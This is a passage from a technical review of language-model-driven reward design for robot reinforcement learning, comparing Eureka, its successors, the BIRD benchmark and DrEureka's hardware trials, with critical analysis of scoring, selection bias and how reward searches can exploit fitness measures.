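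| Quadcopter hovering | Minus the distance from the target point | Tilt, energy use |
| Arm opening a cabinet | 1 if the opening exceeds 0.39, otherwise 0 | Pulling force, quality of the grip |
| One hand turning an object | Successes in a row, each within 0.1 radians of the target | Grip force, strain on the fingers |
| Two hands passing an object | 1 if it ends within 3 centimetres of its goal, otherwise 0 | Force, control in flight |

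The humanoid's F does not distinguish a normal run from the forward squat jump that one of GPT-4's rewards produced. Falls may also lower F very little, because it measures progress per step. A robot that sprints briefly and falls can therefore outscore one that jogs safely to the end. In the search described above, attempts lasted only about 136 steps on average by the end of training, so most ended in a fall if the benchmark's usual limit of 1,000 steps applied. The statistics given to GPT-4 included these lengths, but its analysis did not mention them.

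The 0/1 tests for two-handed tasks seem closer to what a designer wants, but some of them omit requirements stated in the task's written description. One task is described as pouring water from a kettle into a bucket, but F is 1 when the kettle's spout is within 5 centimetres of the bucket, whether or not any water comes out. Another is described as opening a bottle without letting the cap fall. F is 1 when a distance, apparently the gap between cap and bottle, exceeds 3 centimetres, so a cap that drops to the floor would count as a success.

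Some descriptions are wrong. The official text for the DoorCloseInward task describes opening a closed door. GPT-4 writes the reward from the description, while the program ranks it by F. Heng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) warn in *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* that the description and F may conflict when different people write them.

### Results on 29 tasks

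The experiments covered nine tasks from Isaac Gym's own collection and 20 tasks for a pair of Shadow Hands. Eureka's rewards matched or beat the human-written rewards on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 hand tasks, which is 24 of 29, or 83 percent. The paper's abstract says Eureka outperformed human experts on 83 percent of the tasks, but that figure includes ties.

The average gain over the human rewards was 52 percent, on the scale where training directly on F scores 0 and the human reward scores 1. Before averaging, Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3, which keeps a few extreme results from dominating. One reward for opening the cabinet scored 11.98 and would have added another 31 percentage points to the average without the limit. A reward that did worse than training on F counts as zero, so the average does not show how bad the worst results were.

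*Language to Rewards*, the second baseline, did much worse than Eureka on the harder tasks, even when both had tried the same number of rewards. Ma and colleagues attribute this to its fixed terms. They built those terms from pieces of the human rewards where possible, which should have helped the baseline. But they also gave every term the same weight, whereas in the original system the language model chooses the weights. Some of the gap may therefore come from the weights rather than the terms.

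The researchers removed parts of Eureka one at a time to find out which ones mattered. When GPT-4 saw only F and not the statistics on individual terms, the average score on the nine Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6 percent, and the loss was larger for robots with many joints. Two rounds of 16 rewards did better than a single round of 32, so revising the best reward helped more than writing more first attempts. With the weaker model GPT-3.5, Eureka still matched or beat the human-written rewards on most of the nine tasks.

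When Eureka started from a human reward instead of its own first attempt, it outperformed both the human reward and ordinary Eureka on every task tried. The kettle task shows how much a reward can improve without new terms. The human reward has one term for bringing the spout to the bucket and one for each hand's distance from its handle. GPT-4 kept these three terms but changed their shapes and weights. Before the edit, moving the spout one centimetre closer raised the reward as much as moving the fingers of the right hand a total of two centimetres closer. After the edit, it raised the reward as much as about 33 centimetres of finger movement. The success rate rose from 11 to 91 percent, although success does not require any pouring.

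Ma and colleagues suggest that human designers usually know which quantities matter but are less good at turning them into a reward. The kettle result fits that view and also shows that GPT-4 can sometimes choose good numbers, at least when a search keeps the best of sixteen tries.

Eureka's best-known result is a simulated Shadow Hand that spins a pen. The policy first learned to turn the pen to random orientations under a reward that Eureka had found. It then trained further under the same reward on a fixed sequence of orientations that make up a spin. The finished policy spun the pen for many cycles in a row. Policies trained only on the first stage, or only on the spin, did not complete one cycle.

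A search took less than a day on eight NVIDIA A100 graphics processors. Each thousand-trial search by Chiang and colleagues had taken 12 days.

### How far the scores can be trusted

Because each final score averages five fresh training runs, the 83 percent figure is not mainly a product of lucky seeds.

Some selection bias may remain in the final scores. According to an appendix, most experiments report the best of Eureka's five restarts. If the researchers chose that restart by its average score after retraining, the choice again favored lucky runs. With five equally good rewards and five runs for each, the highest average would on average be about half a standard deviation of a single run above the true value. The human reward would get no such boost, because it was not chosen from five.

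Scoring every reward by the best of ten checkpoints favors rewards whose policies' scores fluctuate more. If one policy's scores vary independently around their average with a standard deviation of 0.10 and another's with 0.05, taking the best of ten adds about 0.15 to the first policy's average score and 0.08 to the second's. On the hand tasks, Ma and colleagues observed that training was less smooth on average under Eureka's rewards than under the human-written ones.

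They attribute the rougher training to the PPO settings, which the benchmark's developers had tuned for the human rewards and which all the policies used. Dierkes and colleagues found that the best reward weights can depend heavily on such settings, so Eureka might have done better with settings tuned for its rewards.

The fixed settings also affect which rewards the search finds. According to the first version of the paper, one advantage of reward reflection is that it produces rewards suited to the particular learning algorithm. If someone later trains with another algorithm, the search may turn out to have overfitted to the first. The five fresh runs cannot detect this because they use the same version of PPO with the same settings. Ma and colleagues also tried a second simulator, MuJoCo, where Eureka's humanoid reached a forward speed of 7.68, compared with 5.92 under the official reward.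 But they ran a new search there, so the result does not show whether a reward found in one simulator works in another.

### High fitness and the possibility of gaming

The final scores use the same F as the search, so they cannot show whether the robots behave as a designer would want.

The comparison with human rewards has the same weakness, which is serious on the running tasks. The human-written reward for the humanoid covers posture, heading, energy use and joints at their limits, while F counts only progress. A policy trained on the human reward gives up some speed to satisfy the other terms, and F gives it no credit for this. In the earlier speed example, the search's choice of w = 0.1 beats the designer's w = 0.25 by 150 percent on F, although its true value is far lower. Eureka's results would show a gain over the human reward whether the search had designed a better reward or exploited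 F.

The gains on the hand tasks are easier to believe. The designers of those rewards wanted the same successes that F counts, and many of their rewards rarely achieved them. The kettle reward, for example, led to success only 11 percent of the time, which is bad by almost any standard. The remaining doubt is about how the hands succeed, for instance whether they slam the objects or strain the fingers.

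Ma and colleagues also measured how closely Eureka's rewards agree with the human ones. For each of the nine Isaac Gym tasks, they calculated both rewards at every step of training under a Eureka reward and correlated them. Most correlations were weak, and they were weaker on harder tasks. A few were negative even though the Eureka reward scored much better by F. They suggest that these Eureka rewards may follow new principles of reward design that run counter to human intuition.

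One of the negatively correlated rewards, for the Shadow Hand, suggests a less flattering explanation. Simulators describe an orientation by four numbers called a quaternion, and every orientation has two quaternions, each the negative of the other. The reward multiplies the object's numbers by the target's and adds the products. The sum, q, is 1 or −1 when the object is aligned and 0 when it is half a turn away. GPT-4's code treats q as a distance and pays exp(−0.5 × the smaller of q and 1 − q):

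| q | Angle from the target | Rotation reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 120° | 0.78 |
| 0 | 180° | 1.00 |
| −0.5 | 120° | 1.28 |
| −1 | 0° | 1.65 |

An aligned object with q = 1 earns no more than one half a turn away. The highest reward goes to a correct orientation, but only through the second quaternion for that orientation, which the code does not seem to account for. This reward scored 45 percent above the human one, with a correlation of −0.26, but it looks more like a mistake that happens to work than a new principle.

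A weak or negative correlation is not evidence of gaming either, because two rewards can disagree about many intermediate steps and still favor the same final behavior. The total human reward matters more than the correlation. If policies trained by Eureka had higher F but earned much less of the human reward than policies trained on that reward, they would probably be sacrificing something the designers had included on purpose. Ma and colleagues needed the human reward at every step to calculate the correlations, so they already had the numbers for this check, but they published only the correlations. They could also have measured torque, contact forces and falls in the finished policies without further training.

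GPT-4 may make gaming less likely than a search that varies weights at random. It starts from a description in ordinary language and often proposes sensible terms that F ignores, such as the penalty on effort. It is not shown the formula for F, so it cannot target a loophole in it. But it receives F's value after every round, and the program keeps the highest-scoring proposal. A sensible term is therefore kept only if it raises F, leaves it unchanged, or is part of a reward that scores highest for other reasons.

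Ma and colleagues acknowledge that F may not fully match what people want. They also tried replacing the automatic statistics with human comments on the behavior. Narin (2024), in *Evolutionary Reward Design and Optimization with Multimodal Large Language Models*, also gave the model video of the best policy, and suggests that this can help identify reward hacking. Narin still selected rewards by distance gained per step, so a reward could be selected in the next round even if it produced a fault that the model had already noticed in the video.

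## Comparisons of language-model reward search under equal conditions

Eureka became the usual baseline for this kind of search, and later systems generally report beating it. Their margins are hard to compare because Eureka's own score changes from one paper to the next. Three papers ran it again: Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*; Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *R2E*; and Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*. All three also tested RF-Agent, which searches over a tree of rewards. These are the scores on Isaac Gym's ant, where F is forward speed:

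| Tested by | Language model | Eureka | RF-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 4.87 | 6.22 |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4o | 5.77 | 7.10 |
| Chang and colleagues | Qwen3-Max | 6.59 | 6.72 |
| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.35 | 12.34 |

RF-Agent leads clearly in its own paper, narrowly in the second and not in the third. The much higher scores in the last row may come from longer training, since the MLREF researchers trained each final policy for 20,000 epochs. They took the human-written reward's score, 6.75, from Gao and colleagues instead of measuring it under their own conditions. Eureka's score more than doubled between the two set-ups, so the human-written reward would probably have scored higher too.

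The language model can affect results more than the search method. Gao and colleagues averaged scores over seven Isaac Gym tasks, normalized so that the human-designed reward scores 1. Switching from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4o raised Eureka's average from 0.63 to 2.00, while RF-Agent's lead over Eureka with GPT-4o was 0.68. When Liu and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash with GPT-4o, MLREF's success rate at twisting off a bottle cap fell from 98.7 percent to 4.1 percent.

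The size of the search also matters. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, their own method scored 4.83 on the ant task after 16 candidate rewards, 7.26 after 80 and 7.98 after 120.

A lead in average score can also depend on a single task. MLREF's reported lead of 25.2 percent on Isaac Gym depends on the cabinet task, where the human reward scored 0.11 and training on F scored 0.04, so MLREF's raw score of 0.997 becomes a normalized score of almost 14. On the other six tasks, Eureka has the highest average calculated from the published scores, at 1.64, compared with 1.56 for MLREF and 1.49 for RF-Agent.

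### What the successors change

*A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes CARD, a system that avoids some of the policy training Eureka requires. CARD stores attempts from earlier rounds, labeled as successes or failures, and calculates what each would have scored under a new reward. Unless the successes score higher than the failures in more than about 80 percent of comparisons, CARD skips the training and prompts the language model to revise the reward.

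The comparison uses the average reward per step because many attempts end as soon as the robot succeeds. For example, a success that earns 60 over 100 steps averages 0.6, so it ranks above a failure that earns 200 over 500 steps and averages 0.4, despite the failure's larger total.

CARD used about 14,000 tokens of language-model text per task, compared with 663,000 for Eureka, and roughly matched or beat expert-written rewards on 10 of 12 manipulation tasks. But a reward can pass the screen without being easy to learn from. A large enough bonus for success ranks every successful attempt above every failed one, but gives an untrained arm no guidance on how to succeed. In a door-unlocking task, the language model responded to feedback from the screen by adding such a bonus and also improving the term for gripping, and the success rate rose. The screen does little to prevent gaming, because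 it still counts an attempt as successful if the robot completes the task violently.

RF-Agent changes what the search remembers. Instead of building only on the previous winner, it keeps every reward in a tree that records which reward each one was revised from, and uses Monte Carlo tree search to choose where to continue. Leaving out a small term for the language model's own rating of each reward, a branch's score is

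value + λ√(2 ln(N + 1)/n)

where value measures how well the branch has done, on a scale from 0 to 1, n is the number of visits to the branch, and N is the number of visits to its parent. Suppose that N = 9, one branch has a value of 0.9 after eight visits, and another has 0.6 after one. With λ = 0.5 the scores are 1.28 and 1.67, so the search tries the less explored branch. With λ = 0.1 they are 0.98 and 0.81, and it returns to the better one. The program lowers λ as the search goes on.

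Each revision in RF-Agent is meant to change the reward terms, change only their weights, borrow from strong rewards elsewhere in the search tree, or look for a different approach. With GPT-4o and 80 candidates, RF-Agent averaged 2.68 on the seven Isaac Gym tasks, and Eureka averaged 2.00. Without the cabinet task, the gap is smaller, with averages of 1.34 and 1.19.

R* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2025) separates the structure of a reward from its numerical parameters. The language model revises the structure, and the program also swaps terms between rewards. To set the parameters, the model writes five small programs, called critics, that each compare two short stretches of movement and pick the better one. The search keeps a judgment when at least three critics agree, then adjusts the parameters until the preferred stretches receive more reward. Three of the five would always agree if each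 critic had to pick one stretch, so this filter removes judgments only if critics can call a tie. Across eight manipulation tasks, R* learned faster than Eureka and reached higher final success.

R* sets the reward weights to match the language model's judgment of good movement, then uses F to select among the finished rewards. A critic that rates jerky motion poorly could therefore keep the weight on a smoothness penalty high even when F does not measure smoothness.

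MLREF keeps a pool of named reward terms to reuse. In each round, it tries several revised versions of the pool and merges the terms from the good ones. If every version scores well below the best result so far, it returns to the earlier pool. This prevents a bad round from becoming the starting point for the next, as can happen in Eureka. On ten two-handed tasks, MLREF had an average success rate of 70.8 percent, compared with 66.4 percent for Eureka and 65.1 percent for RF-Agent, but it was the best method on only two of the tasks.

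MLREF's rule for setting weights could weaken safety terms even before F is used to choose between finished rewards. Part of each weight comes from the language model, and the rest depends on the correlation between the term's value and F during training. If a robot uses more torque as it learns to run faster, for example, its torque penalty becomes more negative while F rises, so the correlation is negative and the rule reduces the penalty's weight. Penalties that restrain the robot would often show this pattern.

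Even the ranking of two methods can reverse between papers. *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared reward searches for a robot that crosses a crowd. CARD's policies reached the goal in 91.4 percent of attempts and Eureka's in 86.7 percent. In the BIRD comparison, described next, CARD did worse than the other methods but used about a tenth of their training steps.

### Fourteen methods in one program

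*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces BIRD, a benchmark that expresses 14 published methods as settings of one program. The settings cover how a method writes and screens candidate rewards, trains and evaluates policies, and selects the rewards to revise. Methods that make the same choice for a step share its code. For example, Eureka and RDA both keep the highest-scoring candidate, but Eureka uses a task score and RDA uses a language model's ratings of images of the robot. Differences between their results therefore cannot come from separate implementations of the selection step.

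The researchers ran six of the methods on 21 tasks from four suites:

| Suite | Tasks | Final benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 10 tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer | Share of attempts that succeed |
| MuJoCo | 5 tasks with simple bodies, such as a one-legged hopper | A physical quantity, such as distance traveled |
| Assistax | 4 tasks in which an arm assists a person, such as feeding | Share of time the tool is on target and meets a contact-force condition |
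| HumanoidBench | Walking and crawling | Speed relative to 1 metre per second; for crawling, also time spent inside a tunnel |

Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward. Each search had five rounds of eight candidates and trained 40 policies, except that CARD trained only four. Within a suite, every policy used the same learning algorithm and the same number of training steps. The researchers repeated each search ten times on the first two suites and five times on the others. For Meta-World and MuJoCo they chose a modest PPO set-up because a stronger learner solves several tasks under almost any reasonable reward, which hides the differences between rewards.

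Equal conditions required changes to some methods. Eureka normally writes 16 rewards per round, and RF-Agent normally runs for 11 rounds. REvolve normally evolves its candidates in 13 separate groups, but the researchers used three because eight new rewards per round would have left most of the 13 groups with a single member. The results show how the methods perform with 40 trainings, and a larger budget might favor the methods that the cuts hurt most.

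REvolve did best on three of the four suites and came second to RDA on HumanoidBench. None of the other methods consistently beat another by more than the statistical uncertainty. The large differences that individual papers report mostly disappeared when the methods used the same model, learner and budget.

CARD ran only on Meta-World and MuJoCo. It did worse than the other methods, but the gap was smaller than its tenfold reduction in training would suggest, so extra candidates in each round seem to bring diminishing returns.

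### Thirty choices, four clear gains

To find out which parts of these methods matter, the researchers switched on 30 design choices one at a time. They added each choice to those of Eureka, RDA and CARD that could use it, and ran five repeats on nine tasks from Meta-World and MuJoCo. They divided each change in score by the standard deviation of scores on that task. For example, if the standard deviation is 0.10 and a choice raises the average score from 0.60 to 0.65, the effect is 0.5.

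Four choices clearly helped:

| Choice | What changes |
|---|---|
| Peak own-reward checkpoint | The search evaluates the policy from the point in training where it earned the most under its own candidate reward |
| Summarized feedback | The language model receives a summary of the evaluation |
| Task-success fitness | The search ranks candidates by whether their policies complete the task |
| Four-turn history | The language model sees four turns of its earlier exchanges when it writes the next reward |

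Picking the checkpoint without looking at F helps when a policy gets worse late in training, because it keeps a good reward from looking bad just because its run ended at an unlucky moment. It also avoids favoring lucky F scores, unlike Eureka's practice of taking the highest F reached at any point in training, which showed no clear benefit.

The gain from using task success as the fitness measure is less surprising. The final score on the six Meta-World tasks in this experiment is also the success rate, so the search selects rewards by the same measure used to evaluate them.

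If none of the 30 choices had any effect, about 0.75 of them would still look clearly helpful by chance, because each 95 percent interval has a 2.5 percent chance of falling wholly above zero. Four looked clearly helpful, which is more than chance would normally produce, though one of them could still be a false positive.

Earlier papers presented several of the other 26 choices as important. Feedback on individual reward terms mattered a great deal in Eureka's experiments but brought no clear benefit in BIRD. Newer language models may need this feedback less, or it may matter mainly for robots with many joints, where Ma and colleagues saw the largest losses from removing it. Access to the simulator's source code, advice on writing rewards and larger populations also brought no clear benefit.

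Even revising candidates over several rounds helped less than expected. In a separate test, the researchers had Eureka generate 80 candidates for each of the ten Meta-World tasks and divided them into rounds in different ways. One round of 80, with no feedback, did at least as well as five rounds of 16. With only 16 candidates in total, several rounds beat a single round on three of the harder tasks, made little difference on most others and may have been slightly worse on one. Feedback therefore seems to help most when the task is hard and the search is small.

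### Two recipes from simple choices

The researchers then built a new method from existing parts, starting from RDA. They tested 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks and stopped at one that beat RDA's success rate by 21 percentage points. They called it ERA-U, with U for "unsupervised", because it has no access to the benchmark score during the search.

ERA-U makes five additions to RDA:

1. The language model describes its design in words before writing the reward code.
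2. The search uses the peak own-reward checkpoint.
3. The video judge gives a continuous score.
4. The judge sees numerical data on the robot's state along with the images.
5. The search keeps its current best reward until another beats it.

The winning configuration did better than the previous one partly because it had a larger training budget. The previous configuration led RDA by only one percentage point, but it used about a third of the training steps. The last change added the peak checkpoint and restored the full budget at the same time, so the gain cannot be attributed to the checkpoint alone. The comparison with RDA is still fair because RDA also had the full budget.

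ERA-S, the supervised version, differs from ERA-U only in how it ranks candidates. It uses the success flag on Meta-World and the reference reward on the other suites, whereas ERA-U uses the video judge's rating. The researchers did no further tuning for ERA-S.

The paper ranks all the methods with the kind of rating used in chess. On each task, every run of one method was compared with every run of another, and the run with the higher benchmark score won. Over all 21 tasks, ERA-S came first and ERA-U second. ERA-S clearly beat REvolve, the best of the earlier supervised methods, and ERA-U clearly beat RDA. ERA-U's lead over REvolve is probably too small to be clear, since the paper describes ERA-U as ranking above every supervised method except REvolve. The rating counts wins but not their margins, so it doesn't measure how much better the robots performed.

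Picking the best of 24 configurations risks the same overfitting as picking the best of eighty rewards. The researchers checked for this by excluding first the four tasks used to develop ERA-U, then all seven tasks used at any stage. ERA-S and ERA-U still ranked first and second. This is good evidence that the recipes work beyond the tasks used to choose them, at least by benchmark score.

Both recipes also use RDA's warm starts, in which each new policy begins from the best one found so far, while the other methods train every policy from scratch. As in population-based training, a good final policy may have learned some of its skill from earlier rewards. Warm starts alone showed no clear benefit among the 30 choices, so they probably don't explain the whole lead.

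### Later rounds mostly tune weights

After the first round, language models rarely change the structure of the reward and mainly adjust its coefficients. The BIRD paper gives this as the likely reason later rounds bring only small gains. A search that begins with open-ended programming therefore often ends as weight tuning, a task for which Yang and colleagues used Bayesian optimization.

The researchers also measured how far each round's best reward lay from the benchmark's reference reward. They used EPIC, a distance that ignores differences in scale and certain changes that leave the best policy the same. After removing those differences, it correlates the two rewards over a sample of movements and converts the correlation ρ into a distance:

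distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Identical rewards have a distance of 0, and uncorrelated rewards have a distance of about 0.71. On Meta-World, the rewards from Eureka, RDA and CARD were about 0.2 from the reference, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.92. Randomly generated rewards had a distance of 0.65. On MuJoCo, the distances ranged from 0.3 to 0.45.

Over five rounds of revision on Meta-World, the rewards' average distance from the reference rose slightly, by at most 0.06. Of 40 combinations of method and task, the distance rose significantly in ten and fell significantly in one. On MuJoCo, the rewards from Eureka and RDA moved away from the reference, while those from CARD moved closer. Closeness to the reference also hardly predicted a high benchmark score.

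These figures fit the view that later rounds make small adjustments, but they are indirect evidence. Two rewards that are each 0.2 from the reference could be as much as 0.4 from each other, so a large rewrite could leave the measured distance unchanged. Measuring the distance between successive rewards would test that view directly.

The distances also may not show when a policy exploits a reward through strange behavior, because the sampled movements came from policies that already did the task competently. Two rewards can score competent movement similarly but differ in how they score a robot that hops backward or drags itself along the floor.

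Weight tuning is enough to produce gaming by the search, as the earlier speed example showed.

### Searches that see the score and searches that do not

BIRD calls a method supervised if it uses the benchmark score during the search and unsupervised if it never receives it. Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent and R* are supervised. CARD shows the score to the language model but doesn't rank candidates by it. RDA is unsupervised. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) proposed it in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, partly because success rates are a coarse signal.

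As with Eureka's results, a high score from a supervised search may reflect either better behavior or a loophole in the benchmark. A high score from an unsupervised search is stronger evidence of better behavior because the benchmark was not used to choose the reward.

BIRD's supervised methods rank candidates by the final benchmark score only on Meta-World. On the other suites they rank by the reference reward, so the final score is partly held out on those suites even for supervised methods. For walking, the reference reward combines posture, speed and effort, while the final score measures only speed. But because the two measures overlap, a policy that exploits one may do well on both.

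ERA-U and ERA-S differ only in how they rank candidates, so comparing them can help detect gaming. ERA-S has the higher benchmark rating, which could mean that the score helped it find better behavior or that it exploited the benchmark. Evaluating both on a measure that neither search used would help show which explanation is right. The score probably gave ERA-S useful information if ERA-S also led on that measure, but gaming would be more likely if its lead vanished or reversed.

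BIRD does not report this test separately for the two recipes. Its human raters found that none of the methods, including both recipes, consistently combined success with natural movement on Assistax and HumanoidBench. ERA-U has this problem too, which suggests that hiding the benchmark score is not enough to prevent it. An unsupervised search still uses the video judge's rating as its fitness function, so it can select rewards whose policies only look successful.

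Policies trained with *EvoNav* reached the goal in 93.2 percent of attempts, compared with 89.4 percent for CrowdNav++, an existing method with a hand-designed reward. But they intruded more on people's space, scoring 7.71 against 4.18 on a measure where lower is better. Policies trained on rewards from Eureka and CARD also scored above 7. Zhao and colleagues treat intrusion as a secondary measure. The result resembles gaming by the search, but EvoNav also started from a simplified reward for reaching the goal and avoiding collisions, so the starting reward may have lacked a term for keeping the robot at a distance from people.

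Even an unsupervised search may benefit from prior exposure to the benchmark. All four of BIRD's suites are public, and its researchers acknowledge that information about the tasks may have leaked into the language models. Claude Opus 5 could have written rewards close to the reference because the benchmark's code was in its training data. Part of an unsupervised method's score would then be due to the experts who wrote the reference reward. New tasks with unpublished rewards would remove this doubt. So would a comparison across several language models, which the BIRD researchers did not attempt.

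## Trials on physical robots

Trials on physical robots are expensive, but they provide a held-out test, because a search in simulation cannot have used them to choose its reward. A policy that scores well only by exploiting the simulator should do badly on the real machine. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When the World Is the Test Suite* that researchers rarely measure whether success in simulation carries over to physical robots.

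A good reward can also fail on hardware, because no simulator gets the physics exactly right. The usual remedy is domain randomization, which varies the simulator's properties during training so that the policy learns to work under many slightly different conditions. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) distinguishes visual randomization, which varies properties such as lighting and textures, from dynamics randomization, which varies properties such as mass and joint friction. A robot that walks without a camera needs only dynamics randomization. According to *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026), randomization and system identification, which adjusts the simulator to match measurements of the real robot, make policies robust enough to run on hardware without further training.

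If friction barely varies in training, the robot may slip on a real floor, but if it varies too much, the policy may learn very little. People usually set the ranges for such properties by hand. Xie and colleagues, for example, calibrated their set-up and added random noise before policies trained on Text2Reward's rewards could pick up and stack cubes with a real robot arm. DrEureka has the language model choose the ranges as well as the rewards.

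### From a safety instruction to randomization ranges

DrEureka has four steps:

1. A person adds a safety instruction to the task description. For running, it calls for a steady, level torso at a height of 0.34 metres, smooth leg movements, and joints that stay within their limits.
2. Eureka's usual search runs with this longer prompt and without randomization. It returns a reward and a first policy.
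3. The program changes one physical property of the simulator at a time and runs the first policy again. It records the lowest and highest values at which the policy still succeeds.
4. GPT-4 receives these limits, chooses which properties to randomize and proposes a range for each. It does this sixteen times, and PPO trains new policies with each set of ranges, under the reward from step 2.

These are some of the ranges for the running task:

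| Property | Values tested | Values the first policy tolerated | A range GPT-4 proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0.5 to 5 |
| Added mass (kg) | −10 to 10 | −5 to 5 | −2 to 2 |
| Shift in center of mass (m) | −10 to 10 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Motor strength (1 = normal) | 0 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.75 to 1.75 |
| Change in gravity (m/s²) | −10 to 10 | −1 to 1 | −0.2 to 0.2 |

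GPT-4's output included a reason for each choice. For example, it kept the gravity range small because small changes could stand in for gentle slopes. Narrower ranges also make sense because step 3 tests one property at a time, so a policy that tolerates low friction and weak motors separately may fail when both occur together. When Ma and colleagues trained on the full tolerated ranges instead, the real robot ran more slowly and used more torque at the hips.

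Without the limits from step 3, GPT-4's general knowledge of physics was not enough to set the ranges well. Fifteen of the sixteen resulting policies moved so jerkily that the researchers counted them as failures, and many immediately set off the robot's motor protection. Judging from the published average, the sixteenth ran at about 1.4 metres per second.

Ma and colleagues could not rank the sixteen sets of ranges fairly in simulation, because each policy had trained under different conditions, so they tested all sixteen on the robot. These physical trials helped choose the best final policy but not the reward.

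### Speeds on the real track

The robot was a Unitree Go1, a small quadruped with twelve motors. It had to run along a 5-metre indoor track at 2 metres per second.

| Reward | Randomization ranges | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | Human-designed | 1.32 ± 0.44 | 4.17 |
| Eureka, no safety instruction | None | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DrEureka | None | 1.21 ± 0.39 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka | Human-designed | 1.35 ± 0.16 | 4.83 |
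| DrEureka | GPT-4, average of 16 | 1.66 ± 0.25 | 4.64 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4, best of 16 | 1.83 ± 0.07 | 5.00 |

Plain Eureka had neither the safety instruction nor randomization, so the lack of either could have caused its failure. In the third row, which uses DrEureka's reward without randomization, the robot still ran at 1.21 metres per second. GPT-4's randomization ranges added another 0.45 on average. Most of the gap between Eureka and DrEureka therefore comes from the reward. Ma and colleagues did not try Eureka's reward with randomization, which might have partly fixed the failure.

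DrEureka beat the human design because of its randomization ranges. When both rewards used the human-designed ranges, DrEureka's reached 1.35 metres per second and the human-written one 1.32, which is practically the same, so the table has no evidence that DrEureka's reward was better.

The comparison also favored DrEureka in two ways. The human-designed policy had to learn a range of speeds, while DrEureka's trained only for 2 metres per second. And Margolis and colleagues had developed the human-written reward for a different robot, the Mini Cheetah. Ma and colleagues say that the exact ranking matters less than whether an automated design can work on a real robot at all.

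### Why F favored the reward that failed

The order was reversed in simulation, where Eureka's policy ran at 1.83 metres per second and the policy from DrEureka's reward, also trained without randomization, ran at 1.70. If both held those speeds steadily, the fitness function F would give them about 0.89 and 0.70 per time step. A search choosing between the two rewards by F would therefore pick Eureka's, even though the robot trained with it could not take a step on the real track.

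This is the clearest case of gaming by the search in the hardware evidence. The simulated robot ran with three feet and its hip dragging on the ground. Nobody wanted this gait, but F did not measure the dragging. The real robot fell on its face at the starting line. The failure is also overfitting to the simulator, since the gait worked only there. However, the dragging was already visible in simulation, so a person watching the video could have rejected the policy without testing it on a robot.

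Eureka's reward had three terms:

exp(−(v − v*)²/2) − 0.25 × (change in action) − 0.25 × (speed of body rotation)

Two of these are penalties that F ignores, so the search had kept terms for more than speed. But no term covered height, tilt or joint limits. The rotation penalty may have encouraged the dragging, because a body that rests partly on the ground rotates less. DrEureka's reward multiplies five factors, including one for height. A robot whose torso was 15 centimetres too low would lose more than half the reward for that step, however fast it ran.

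The result fits the warning from Ma and colleagues that simulation scores favor rewards without safety terms. They chose not to add such terms to the finished reward by hand, because someone would have to define them, and a term weighted too heavily could make the robot overly cautious. With the instruction in the prompt, GPT-4 could balance safety against speed as it wrote each reward.

The instruction changed what GPT-4 proposed, but F still measured only how well the robot tracked the commanded speed. The instruction therefore works only if GPT-4 follows it nearly every time. Suppose each reward had a 2 percent chance of leaving out posture. The chance that at least one of eighty candidates left it out would then be about 80 percent, and the search would choose that candidate if its robot tracked the speed best. Including posture in F would have prevented this.

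### How much the prompts gave away

A person chose the reward terms for DrEureka's running task, although the paper describes DrEureka as working without human supervision. The safety instruction lists target speed, torso height, level posture, joint limits and smooth movement, and the final reward has exactly one factor for each. GPT-4 chose the shapes and weights of these factors and decided to multiply them.

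The prompt for plain Eureka specified only the speed, so the difference between 0 and 1.21 metres per second measures how much a detailed list of requirements helped. A general request for safety might have helped much less.

The other prompts also contained expert hints. The prompt for turning a cube in a robot hand included a suggested rotation speed of about 0.25 radians per second and a suggested penalty on fingers that stray far from their starting position. GPT-4 also received the measured mass of the real cube, 0.046 kilograms, when it set the randomization ranges. The yoga ball prompt included a suggested scale for a torque penalty, though the final reward contained no torque term. A separate hint described the simulated ball as solid and the real one as hollow and bouncy.

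Such hints take an engineer minutes to write, whereas tuning weights takes many training runs, so DrEureka may still save work. The main risk is then that the engineer forgets to mention something. In the cube task, for example, the human-written reward penalized torque and mechanical work. The prompt included a request for smooth and steady movement but nothing about effort, and DrEureka's final reward has no penalty on torque or mechanical work.

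### A cube and a yoga ball

The cube task used the LEAP hand, a low-cost robot hand with sixteen joints. The hand had to turn the cube as far as possible in twenty seconds, using a policy that could sense the positions of the hand's joints but not the cube.

| Design | Rotation (radians) | Time before dropping the cube (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.24 ± 1.66 | 20.0 |
| DrEureka, average of 16 | 4.67 ± 3.55 | 16.3 |
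| DrEureka, best of 16 | 9.39 ± 4.15 | 20.0 |

DrEureka's best policy turned the cube about one and a half times, compared with half a turn for the human design. That is 2.9 times as far, or 190 percent more, although Ma and colleagues give the gain as nearly 300 percent in their introduction. The average policy turned the cube farther than the human design but dropped it sooner. Anyone using DrEureka for this task would have to try many policies on the hand to find a good one. Ma and colleagues list as a limitation that they have no way to choose among policies beforehand.

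F for this task counts rotation only up to 0.25 radians per second, because the simulator sometimes reported absurdly high speeds that would have inflated a candidate's score. The cap is a simple defense against one kind of gaming, and the best policy still averaged nearly twice that speed on the real hand. GPT-4's reward had no such strict cap and continued to rise at higher speeds.

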